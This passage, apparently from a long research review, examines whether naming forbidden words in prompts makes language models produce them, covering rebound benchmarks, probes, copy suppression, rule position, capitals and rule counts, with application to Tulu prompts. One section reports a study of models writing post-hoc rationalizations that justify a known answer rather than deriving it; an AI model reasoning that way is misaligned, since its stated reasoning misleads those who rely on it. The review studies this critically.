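|---|---|
| P0 added up overlapping spellings and cut off the total at 1 | Some words appeared more expected than they were |
| The logit lens applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer | It distorted the prediction at the layer that matters most |
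| Patching reused a stored state that earlier patches had changed | The effect of one patch could leak into the next |
| Confidence intervals treated answers to the same prompt as independent | The intervals were too narrow |
| Prompts lacked the chat format, and batches had padding on the wrong side | The model did not see its instructions in the usual form |
| No one checked how often the signs of failure also occurred in successes | A common feature could pass for a cause |
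| A stated minimum P0 of 0.2 was never applied | The prompts did not match their description |

The missing comparison with successes shows why the corrections matter. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the negation in 89.6% of failures, but it did the same in 92.6% of successes, so this pattern is not a convincing cause of the failures.

The corrected study still covers only one model with seven billion parameters, and larger models may rely less on word patterns learned in training. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) examined how strongly models rely on overall word frequency when they predict the next word. Within a family, larger models tended to rely on it less, and all the models relied on it less as a coherent text went on. But overall frequency is not the same as P0. "Hatch" is a fairly rare word that becomes almost certain after "Don't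 count your chickens before they", and a larger model may give it an even higher probability there.

Models that reason before they answer may also obey bans more often. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using a set of forbidden words, as in the party game Taboo. Without reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced an acceptable description 24.7% of the time when it wasn't told about the ban and 72.2% when it was. Turning on reasoning raised the second figure further. Rana's model had to give its one-word answer immediately, so it couldn't check the answer against the ban and revise it.

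Some evidence suggests that strong expectations still matter in newer models, though it concerns facts, not word bans. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, false statements about films, books and similar subjects. If a model had already given its own answer, it was less likely to accept the false statement when the subject was well known. For example, Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 84.6% of obscure subjects and 53.8% of famous ones. But when the models saw the statement before answering, four of the five accepted it at least 94% of the time, however famous the subject.

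Testing only one-word answers is as serious a limit as testing only one model. In a longer text, the model can rephrase a sentence to avoid the forbidden word, which should make a ban easier to follow, but there are also more places where the word could appear. The measurements inside the model cover only the target's first token, although the main results held for the 1,071 prompts whose target is usually spelled as a single token. Numerical rounding also changed the probabilities slightly between batches, typically by 0.003 but once by 0.18, so a few borderline prompts may be in the wrong group.

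### What this predicts for Kannada words in Tulu

The violation curve can't be used to estimate failure rates for Tulu. It describes English prompts with one forbidden word and no substitute, whereas the Tulu prompt listed pairs of words and asked for whole replies. Devadiga and Chopra also did not measure token probabilities, so the P0 of *naanu* in their experiment is unknown.

*Naanu* is very common in Kannada, and the model kept using it even after the grammar notes had supplied *yān*, so its P0 was probably high wherever a reply needed "I". If Tulu follows the English pattern, banning frequent words like *naanu* should produce most of the list's benefit, but these words should also make up most of the listed Kannada words that remain. Banning Kannada words that the model would seldom have written should change little. An author with room for only a few entries would then do best to list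 the words the model most often writes by mistake when it hasn't been told to avoid them.

Two differences could make the Tulu list work better than the curve implies. Each entry gives an alternative to the banned word, which many of Rana's prompts lacked. The grammar notes and examples may also lower the P0 of the Kannada words, since a page of Tulu makes Kannada a less likely continuation. But Rana's model had learned the English alternatives well, while a model asked for Tulu may have barely learned *yān*.

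Researchers could check this with Llama 3.1 70B, the only model in the Tulu study whose weights are public. They could record the probabilities of *naanu* and *yān*, with and without the list, at each point where a Tulu speaker would write *yān*, then do the same for the other pairs. If the English result carries over to Tulu, the words with the highest P0 will show both the largest drops in probability and the most remaining violations.

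## Whether naming a forbidden word makes it more likely

The instruction "Never write *naanu*" itself contains *naanu*, and models often repeat words from their prompts. Many people who write prompts therefore suspect that naming a forbidden word makes it more likely to appear. They usually compare this to "don't think of a white bear", the best-known example in psychology of an instruction that defeats itself. Researchers have looked for the same effect in language models, but their studies have measured several different things.

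### The white bear in people

Dostoevsky wrote that a person who tries not to think of a polar bear will have it constantly in mind. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested this in an experiment in 1987. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews the research that followed and describes the usual design. Two groups spend a few minutes thinking freely and signal whenever a white bear comes to mind. In the next phase, one group also has to suppress the thought. In the last phase, everyone may think about anything again, and the group that had suppressed the thought usually reports it more often than the other group. Psychologists call this the rebound effect.

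Wegner and colleagues first explained it, as *Taming the white bear* recounts, by suggesting that people link the bear to whatever they use to distract themselves, and that these things later remind them of it. In Wegner's later theory, called ironic process theory, an effortful process looks for other things to think about while an effortless one keeps checking for the forbidden thought. The checking keeps that thought easy to recall when the effort stops.

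The evidence for this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. While people are trying not to think of a white bear, they usually think of it less than the control group does, unless they have to do another demanding task at the same time. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* argues that switching between the tasks may cause that exception. The later rebound, when people think of the bear more after they stop suppressing the thought, is small to medium on average. It was reversed in 18% of the cases in one meta-analysis and 46% in another, and in the second it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias in small studies.

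The analogy with word bans is also loose because rebound occurs after the experimenter lifts the instruction, whereas a ban in a prompt applies to the whole reply. The comparable human result comes from the suppression phase, when suppression mostly works.

### Three different claims

| Claim | What researchers have to compare |
|---|---|
| The word stays represented inside the model | The model's internal state with the ban and without any mention of the word |
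| The word becomes more probable | Its probability with the ban and without any mention |
| The word appears more often | Its frequency in replies with the ban and without any mention |

The first claim is almost certainly true, because a ban on a particular word can only work if the model still has some information about that word when it might write it. The second claim, priming, doesn't follow from this, because the model could use that information to make the word less likely. A word can also become more likely without readers noticing. If its probability rises tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, it will still almost never appear.

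Rana's data in *Semantic Gravity Wells* allow a test of the second and third claims. Naming the word raised its probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, or about 410 of the 2,500 prompts (16%). Priming therefore occurred in a minority of cases. Across all the prompts, the word had an average probability of about 49% without the ban and appeared in about 23% of the sampled answers with it. (These averages combine Rana's group figures and are approximate because the sampling left out improbable words.) The ban roughly halved the word's frequency, so the third claim is false for this model and these prompts taken as a whole.

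This is consistent with the Tulu and Taboo experiments, in which models did better when the prompt named the words to avoid, although the Tulu list also supplied substitutes.

### ReboundBench

Mann and colleagues make the strongest claim of a white-bear effect in language models, concluding that models become more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 English prompts they built from templates. Each prompt sets a topic, forbids a word and then continues with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. One example asks for a text about farm animals, forbids any mention of sheep and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The distracting text is related to the topic, grammatical filler with little content, or a repetition of the surrounding text. The researchers recorded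 the probability of the forbidden word as the next token after this text, and didn't have the models write replies.

Their main measure is the rebound score, in bits, where one bit means a doubling of probability:

rebound = log₂ P(word after this distractor) − average log₂ P(word after the longest distractors)

Both terms come from prompts that contain the ban. Mann and colleagues use the longest 5% of distractors as the baseline because they assume the instruction's effect has mostly worn off by then. By this measure, rebound appeared immediately after the instruction in most models. It was strongest with related text and weakest with repetition.

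A positive rebound score doesn't show that the ban raised the word's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "sheep" has a probability of 4% just after the farm prompt without a ban, 1% with a ban, and 0.1% with a ban followed by a thousand tokens of other text. The ban has cut the probability from 4% to 1%, but the rebound score is still +3.3 bits because 1% is ten times 0.1%. "Sheep" could become less likely with distance because the topic of farm animals is further away, or because models tend to repeat recent words. An instruction to *include* sheep might produce the same decline.

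Mann and colleagues also define a suppression score that makes the right comparison:

suppression = average of [log P(word without the ban) − log P(word with the ban)]

The distractor has the same length in both cases, and a negative score would mean the ban had backfired. In the invented example, the score is positive. However, the paper reports its results as rebound scores and gives no values for this score. It also reports that rebound intensifies with longer distractors, which is hard to reconcile with a score that must average zero at the longest lengths.

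The choice of models adds to the doubt. At least five of the nine (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Bloom-560M, OPT-2.7B and GPT-NeoX-20B) had no instruction tuning. For such a model, "do not mention sheep" works less as an instruction than as evidence that the document is about sheep. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, showed little rebound or even a negative score, as one would expect if a ban worked at first and gradually wore off. But instruction tuning isn't the whole explanation, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the untuned Pythia-410M had almost the same average score, about 6 bits above GPT-OSS-20B's.

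The researchers then switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. Attention heads are the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer, and this model has over 1,000. Switching off most heads made little difference, but a few changed the forbidden word's logit by up to 4 in either direction. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that lowered the logit most were in layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. This test shows that these heads affect the word's logit, but a head that copies any recently mentioned noun would produce the same result. Distinguishing such heads from ones that respond to the prohibition would require a prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding them.

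### What stays inside the model

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested the first claim directly. They chose 17 concepts, such as knives, passwords and white bears, and wrote 136 requests that might bring them up. Each request had five versions:

| Version | Example, after "Describe an arctic environment" |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing added |
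| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description" |
| Direct ban | "Do not mention white bear" |
| Indirect ban | A ban on mentioning a large white mammal of the arctic |
| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers" |

They then trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates, from 0 to 1, whether a given concept is present. The table shows the average estimates when the probes used the tokens associated with the concept.

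| Layer | Absent | Direct ban | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

A forbidden concept was nearly as easy to detect as a requested one, and far easier to detect than an absent one. Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that in a true white-bear effect, forbidding a concept would make it easier to detect than just mentioning it, and that their results don't consistently support this.

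There are exceptions in the early layers. The largest came when the probes used only the last token of the prompt, and the estimate at layer 3 was 0.67 for the ban and 0.37 for the mention. Word order may explain this, because the ban ends with "white bear" and the request to include one ends with "in the description", so the ban's last token is much closer to the concept.

An obvious objection is that the words "white bear" are in the prompt, so any competent probe should find them. The indirect bans are meant to answer this, because they never name the concept. Averaged over layers, the estimates kept the same order in all three models that the researchers tested:

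| Model | Absent | Indirect ban | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The probes were therefore detecting more than a string of letters. But a similar objection still applies, because "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" describes a polar bear, and a model that reads it will represent that meaning whether or not the sentence is a ban. A fairer control would use the same description in a request to include the animal.

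Another experiment avoids most of this problem by examining the reply instead of the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". They then measured how strongly the hidden states at each token of that sentence matched a vector for the word. In every model they tested, the match was weaker with "don't think about" than with "think about", but still above the baseline. In some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the match had fallen to the baseline by the last layer even when the model was told to think about the word, so the word had practically no effect on the text.

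### Whether it leaks into the text

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how similar in meaning each of Llama's outputs was to the forbidden concept, and how many outputs named it.

| Version | Similarity | Outputs naming the concept | Outputs analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.275 | 10.0% | 408 |
| Mentioned | 0.395 | 48.3% | 408 |
| Direct ban | 0.284 | 0% | 375 |
| Indirect ban | 0.282 | 0% | 380 |
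| Unrelated ban | 0.299 | 12.3% | 408 |

The researchers excluded outputs that broke the ban from their analyses of suppression, so the zeros are not evidence of perfect obedience. If every missing output was excluded for this reason, the actual failure rates were 8.1% for the direct ban and 6.9% for the indirect one. Both are still below the 10.0% for prompts that never mentioned the concept, so the bans may have had little effect here, but they did not make the concept more likely to appear.

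The direct ban scored significantly higher on similarity than no mention at all, with a difference of 0.012 in matched pairs, a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage, which seems plausible for some topics. When they forbade any mention of self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care.

The unrelated ban makes this reading doubtful, because it produced a higher similarity than the direct ban. The two averages aren't directly comparable, since the one for the direct ban leaves out the outputs that named the concept. But a ban on flowers doesn't mention white bears, so it can't cause that concept to leak into the reply. Something else about adding an instruction, perhaps a change in the length or style of the reply, can evidently shift the similarity by at least this much.

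### Reasoning around a forbidden answer

A stronger case that bans can do hidden harm comes from research on training data. Developers often have a question and a good answer but no reasoning that connects them, so they show a model both and ask it to write the missing steps. The model may then justify the answer instead of working it out. A common remedy is to add "do not reveal the answer until the end". Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 5,000 examples for each type of prompt.

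They measured the model's dependence on the answer in three ways. The first is word overlap, the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning. The second, which they call trajectory anchoring, is the fall in entropy (H) when the model can see the answer:

trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [H(without the answer) − H(with the answer)]

A high value means seeing the answer makes the model much surer of each next word. The third is how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning. The scores below are scaled against reference texts, and lower is better.

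| Prompt | Word overlap | Trajectory anchoring | Predictability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| "Do not reveal" | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The restriction slightly reduced the use of the answer's words but made the writing depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues explain this with Wegner's theory, suggesting that the model has to keep checking its words against the answer to avoid it.

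The design's one advantage over the other studies is that the answer is in the context with or without the restriction, so only the prohibition changes. But greater dependence is not the same as priming, and the forbidden words became slightly rarer. A text that avoids a word is easier to predict if you know the word, so trajectory anchoring could rise because the model follows the prohibition.

The prompt in the last row has the model write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then fill it in. It lowered all three scores. But the outline also adds a planning stage, and Peng and colleagues didn't test an outline combined with a ban, so the results don't show whether a positive instruction works better than a ban.

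### Copy suppression

Models also contain a mechanism that can make a mentioned word *less* likely. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analysed one attention head in layer 10 (counting from zero) of GPT-2 Small. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

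Other heads do the opposite and copy earlier words, and the balance between the two changes during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia models at different points in training on unfinished sentences that name Mary and John, then name John again as he hands someone a drink. The correct next word is "Mary". Early in training, the smallest of their three main models chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, worse than chance, because copying heads promoted the repeated "John". At that stage, the head that would later suppress "John" put less than 1% of its attention on the repeated mention. By the end of training, the model strongly preferred "Mary".

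Mann and colleagues describe copy suppression as lowering the probability of words that the model treats as forbidden, but the mechanism doesn't require a prohibition. It acts when the model is about to repeat a word from the context. If a model is about to write *naanu* and the prompt contains *naanu*, this triggers copy suppression even if the prompt only mentions the word in passing. A ban that names the word could therefore benefit by accident.

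This would also fit Rana's finding that bans tend to lower the probability of strongly expected words, and that when a ban on an unexpected word fails, it typically raises that word's probability. When the model doesn't expect a word, copy suppression has no prediction to act on, so little may counteract the copying heads. This is a conjecture, since neither study of these heads tested word bans. If it is right, mentioning a strongly expected word neutrally should reproduce part of the effect of banning it, which researchers could test.

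### Leaving the word unnamed

If naming a word is risky, a prompt can describe what to avoid without naming it, or ask only for what is wanted. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for Claude users, recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it replaces a ban on Markdown with a request for flowing paragraphs. Yet it also suggests forbidding openings such as "Here is..." by quoting them, presumably because they are hard to describe any other way.

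*Semantic Gravity Wells* suggests three alternatives to "Do not say Paris": forbidding the whole category ("Do not mention any cities"), asking for general geographic terms, or hinting at the word through a rhyme. Rana tested none of them and expects them to help only where naming the word raises its probability. They might help in slightly more cases, because mentioning the word could push its probability up somewhat even when the ban as a whole lowers it. But they could also work less well than naming the word, which cut its probability by about 56 percentage points on average in the highest range of P0. A vaguer instruction would have to match that reduction.

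The case for positive wording has a similar gap. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of instructions that matched their usual coding habits, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower when instructions went against those habits. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but did not test whether rewriting a ban as steps for using X improves compliance.

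Ramnauth and Scassellati's comparison of direct and indirect bans is the closest thing to a direct test. At the last layer, the probes gave the concept an average score of 0.67 with the indirect ban and 0.85 with the direct one, so leaving out the name weakened the concept inside the model. The output hardly changed. The similarity scores were 0.282 and 0.284, and the possible failure rates of 6.9% and 8.1% differ by only five outputs. The researchers didn't design the experiment to compare the two kinds of ban, so they could have missed a small advantage for either.

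For Tulu, a ban that doesn't name the forbidden word might read "use the Tulu word for 'I', not the Kannada one". This keeps the Kannada word *naanu* out of the prompt, but it works only if the model has already learned both words and which language each belongs to. Models are poor at identifying loanwords, so that is a lot to assume for anything rarer than a pronoun. A list of Tulu words without their Kannada counterparts would also avoid naming the forbidden words, and would supply the correct ones.

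## Position, emphasis and the number of rules

Prompt writers often try to strengthen a ban with salience cues, such as putting the list of banned words first, writing it in capitals or repeating it. Devadiga and Chopra used several of these cues in the Tulu prompt and reported how much each one mattered.

| Change to the Tulu prompt | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| List early instead of late | 3–5 points |
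| Capitals and words such as "CRITICAL" instead of plain text | 4–6 points |
| Parts of the prompt in five random orders | 2–4 points |
| Checklist before the reply | 7 points in the text, about 4 in the ablation |

Deleting only the checklist from the full prompt raised contamination by 4 points in each of the three models, so 4 points is the better estimate of the checklist's effect. The 7-point figure comes from comparing the third and fourth prompts, which differ in more than the checklist.

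The placement result is hard to interpret because the study describes the prompt inconsistently. In the main text, the list is the second of five parts and takes up 600 tokens. The appendix gives it 400 tokens and at one point calls it the first part, though both versions of the prompt total about 2,800 tokens. The study also doesn't specify where the "late" list stood, or whether the 3–5 points refer to contamination or grammar.

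Effects this small should be reported with error bars. Suppose a cue cuts the number of contaminated replies from 9 to 5 on the same 100 questions, with four replies improving and none getting worse. If the cue had no effect, four changed replies would still all go the same way one time in eight. At least six replies would have to change, all in the same direction, for that probability to fall below the usual 5% threshold. A single run of 100 questions therefore can't establish an effect of 3–5 points. The checklist's effect is more credible because it was the same size in three models.

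### Position in the prompt and position in the list

A much larger study found almost no link between a rule's position and how often models followed it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) introduced the Constraint Saturation Evaluation benchmark. Each prompt asks for a short text on a topic and gives between 1 and 12 rules, drawn from 36 types and listed in random order. A program checks every rule, so no other model has to judge the answer. The 15 models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus.

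For each list length, Vasileva correlated a rule's place in the list with whether models followed it. The correlations averaged 0.029 in absolute value. Later rules did slightly better in lists of three and eleven rules, and slightly worse in lists of five and ten.

A correlation of 0.029 sounds like nothing, but it can hide a difference as large as the one in the Tulu study. With eight rules, models followed each one about 41% of the time. If the correlation counts every pass and failure separately, the gap between the first and last rule is roughly the correlation times the standard deviation of the outcomes, times the distance between the two positions in standard deviations:

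gap ≈ 0.029 × 0.49 × (7 / 2.29) ≈ 0.043

That is about 4 percentage points. Vasileva's result is therefore evidence against a consistent advantage for early rules, but not against a 3–5 point effect in a particular prompt.

The two studies also moved different things. Vasileva shuffled rules within a short list, where the first and last are rarely more than a few hundred tokens apart. Moving the Tulu list from the start of the prompt to the end takes it past about 2,000 tokens of grammar and examples. It also changes how the model processes those tokens, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The model can therefore use the list while processing the grammar and examples only if the list comes first. This might explain an advantage for early placement, though neither study tested this explanation.

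Another possibility is that models favour different positions, so their biases cancel out in an average. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models up to 20 rules for writing emails, reviews and similar texts. Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early rules more often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral followed later ones more often.

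The preference for early rules may be partly an artefact. A rule can be 18th only in a list of at least 18 rules, and nearly all the models did worse with more than 15. Late positions would therefore look worse even if position had no effect. The preference for late rules is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias.

Other studies don't show a general rule about position either. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, a 2025 study of prompts with up to ten instructions, found no consistent relationship between position and success. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov's review of their results in *Instruction Capacity* (2026), position hardly mattered in short lists. In lists of 150 to 200 words, models missed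 late words noticeably more often than early ones, but the difference disappeared in the longest lists.

The position of the whole instruction can matter much more than the order within it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared prompts for classifying single sentences. Moving the instruction away from the question, to a place before the input, greatly reduced every tested model's accuracy, often by tens of points. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change shifted accuracy by between −6.3 and +4.3 points. The classification prompts were short, so distance alone can't explain the loss. To find out where a list works best, an author has to test it with the model and task in question.

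### Capitals and labels

Capitalising words increases a model's attention to them, in the technical sense. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) capitalised the words that contained the answer in questions from standard tests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the attention on those words by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 1.85 points when the rest of the text was in lower case, and average gains in other models were as high as 8.95 points. In text-only reasoning models, accuracy typically changed by less than half a point.

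Alternating capitals, as in "wRoNg", drew even more attention than full capitals but lowered accuracy, by almost 14 points in the worst case. Capitalising the whole text raised attention on the answer by only 1.16 points, so a prompt written entirely in capitals loses much of the contrast.

These results don't show that capitals make a ban stronger, because Dillitzer and colleagues capitalised the correct answer, which hints at what to say rather than what to avoid. Capitalising the banned word itself may also make the ban harder to apply, since *NAANU* and *naanu* are different tokens and the model would have to connect them. Capitalising "never" and leaving *naanu* as it would appear in the reply avoids this.

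Labels can have much larger effects when they tell the model which instruction takes priority. *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models conflicting instructions and guidance about which one to follow. With the guidance in the system prompt, GPT-4o obeyed the main instruction 36.6% of the time. Explicitly marking that instruction raised the figure to 71.4%.

| Model | System prompt, unmarked | System prompt, marked | User's message, unmarked | User's message, marked |
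|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 16.9% | 38.7% | 19.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama-70B | 33.0% | 75.8% | 37.4% | 79.7% |
| Claude | 44.3% | 76.8% | 45.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 71.4% | 46.9% | 75.1% |

According to the study, whether the instruction goes in the system prompt or the user's message has minimal impact compared with marking it. That holds for Claude, but Qwen did 15 points better with the marked instruction in the user's message than in the system prompt.

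A marker that shows which of two conflicting instructions takes priority gives the model new information, whereas capitals only emphasize an instruction it already has. The word "CRITICAL" may do some of each. The Tulu study compared plain text with a combination of asterisks, capitals and strong words, so the 4–6 point gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Its prompt also contained little that conflicted with the list of prohibited words, which may be why the gain was much smaller than in *Control Illusion*.

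### How success falls as rules are added

The number of rules had a much clearer effect than their order in Vasileva's study. Averaged over all models and rule types, the chance of following any one rule in a list of *k* rules was close to:

success per rule = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

A single rule succeeds 72% of the time, and each additional rule reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. With eight rules, this gives:

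72.0% × 0.922⁷ = 72.0% × 0.566 ≈ 40.8%

The observed rate was 40.7%. Vasileva fitted the formula to lists of up to eight rules, and its predictions for lists of nine to twelve were off by 0.2 percentage points on average.

The chance of following every rule falls much faster. With eight rules, models followed all of them in 5.7% of cases. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell below 50% at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

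Vasileva explains the collapse by treating the chances of following each rule as nearly independent, so that they multiply. But raising the average rate of 0.408 to the eighth power gives only 0.08%, which is too low. One reason is that models differ widely. GPT-5.5 followed 80.2% of individual rules at this length, which would give about 17% for all eight. Failures also cluster somewhat. For example, a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number.

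Some of the decline comes from problems with output length and formatting rather than forgotten rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the steepest fall, keeping about 72% of its success with each additional rule. But many of its answers lacked the tags that marked the final text, so the program scored its reasoning as well. In a later run with a larger output budget, the figure rose from 73% to 88%. A model that reaches its output limit before finishing its answer can fail many rules at once, even if it understood them.

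### Words, letters and structure

Word bans survived the added rules better than almost anything else.

| Rule | Success alone | Average over lists of 1–12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid one word | 98% | 90% |
| Avoid one letter | 47% | 51% |

With eight or more rules, models still avoided the forbidden word about 87% of the time. Rules about structure lost 7.3% of their initial success with each added rule, about twice the 3.6% for rules about words and letters. Vasileva's explanation is that a model has to keep track of a sentence count throughout the text, while avoiding a word is a simple yes-or-no choice.

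But the test is also easier to pass. Any reply without the word counts as a success, including a refusal, an unfinished answer, or a reply that would never have contained the word anyway. The study doesn't report baseline probabilities, so it can't show how many of the successes came from obeying the ban. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, bans on unlikely words also seemed to work well, mainly because the model had little tendency to use those words in the first place.

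Letter bans are much harder to follow, even when they are the only rule. A common letter occurs in a large share of English words, and the model processes tokens, not letters, so it has to know how each token is spelled. Adding rules hardly lowered the success rate, which was still 45% in lists of eight or more. In 70.6% of the cases where a model tried to comply and failed, the forbidden letter first appeared in the opening fifth of the text. Vasileva concludes that models fail at the start rather than losing track later, but a common letter would also appear early in any text written without trying to avoid it.

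Some models broke the letter ban by talking about it. One answer restated the rule as a requirement to use no letter "k", which of course contains a "k". Vasileva sorted the 5,267 failures into four groups:

| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| The forbidden letter appeared in the text itself | 4,022 |
| The model declined and used the letter in its explanation | 989 |
| The model restated the rule using the letter | 210 |
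| Upper and lower case caused a false match | 46 |

Claude models produced 130 of the 210 restatements. (The accompanying text gives the total as 114.) These failures are only 4% of the total, and they don't show that naming the letter made the model more likely to use it elsewhere. But they are a problem for automatic counts of forbidden words. If a model prints "I have avoided *naanu*" after completing the Tulu checklist, a simple search will mark the reply as contaminated.

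Vasileva also wrote prompts with contradictory rules, such as banning a letter while requiring a word that contains it. Models included the required words at least 73% of the time and obeyed the letter ban at most 7% of the time. But when a ban on digits contradicted a demand for numbers written in digits, models usually obeyed the ban, so they don't consistently put requirements ahead of prohibitions. They may follow whichever rule is easier to satisfy.

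### Whether a list of 50 words is one rule or fifty

If every word on the Tulu list counted as an average rule, the formula would predict a success rate of 72.0% × 0.922⁴⁹, or about 1.3%, per word. This extrapolates far beyond the range Vasileva tested, and the prediction is clearly wrong for Tulu, where 88% of replies avoided all 50 watchlist words once the prompt included the list.

One reason is that most entries don't matter in any given reply. A model answering a question about food may need "I" and "what" but not "where". A list of 50 words also repeats one operation, whereas Vasileva's prompts combined tasks as different as counting sentences and solving puzzles. Still, finding the right entry among many similar ones could get harder as the list grows.

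Kutomanov measured this difficulty with rules similar to the entries in the Tulu list. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Every occurrence of a listed word was a separate test with one correct answer, which gave 642,430 tests from 2,958 requests. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19.

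By this measure, the list is more than one rule, because longer lists cause more errors. But its difficulty also depends on how often the entries apply, so the number of words alone is a poor guide. The exact limit doesn't carry over to Tulu, because GPT-4o mini is an old, small model and its input contained the listed words, as in the Mandarin translation experiment.

Newer models can probably handle longer lists. In the tests by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, the best model of 2025 included 68% of 500 required words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* repeated the test with 2026 models and found the improvement its title describes. These tests asked models to include words rather than avoid them, but both tasks require the model to use a long list.

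How researchers count rules also affects their results. Vasileva's rules each ban a single word. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) treats a ban on given keywords as one instruction, which GPT-4o followed 95% of the time. Purpura and colleagues do the same and report success rates from 75% for Mixtral to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their scoring counts a partial score of at least one half as a pass, so a reply could apparently use some of the forbidden words and still pass.

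A direct test would keep ten frequently needed Kannada–Tulu word pairs in the prompt and add 0, 40 or 190 pairs that the questions never require. If the model used the ten Kannada words more often as the list grew, authors would have a reason to keep lists short. An unchanged rate would mean that the extra entries do no harm.

### Checking, repeating and long conversations

Vasileva showed three models their own answers and asked them to correct any violations. The share of answers that followed every rule didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus, but it rose by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Having the models write a plan first made no consistent difference.

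With the Tulu checklist, the model is instead supposed to check before it replies, but it has no text to check unless it writes a draft first. The checklist may therefore help mainly by reminding the model of the prohibited words at the end of the prompt. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which repeating the instruction at the end often restored success on combined rules to 90–100%. In an earlier test with conversations of up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models followed by 22.3 points on average.

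Repetition is likely to matter most in long conversations. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that as a conversation went on, models became less likely to obey prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points, but kept following requirements to include something. The study attributes this mainly to the growing amount of text that competes with the original instruction for attention. Mann and colleagues assumed the same gradual weakening when they measured rebound after distracting text.

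Another explanation the study considers is that a required phrase, once used, stays in the conversation as an example for the next reply, while a successful ban leaves nothing to copy. The paper argues that this can't explain the whole pattern. If it explains part of it, substitutions should last longer than plain bans, because every correct *yān* stays in the context as an example of the right word, though a single *naanu* would also stay as an example of the wrong one.

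## Word bans in commercial assistants

Models use the Kannada word *naanu* when writing Tulu because Kannada dominates the text they learn from. They can also overuse words that are rare in that text. By April 2026, OpenAI's models used "goblin" in English metaphors so often that OpenAI had forbidden it in the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. That habit came from later training, in which developers reward some answers over others. A prompt rule has to work against both kinds of habit.

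### OpenAI's goblins

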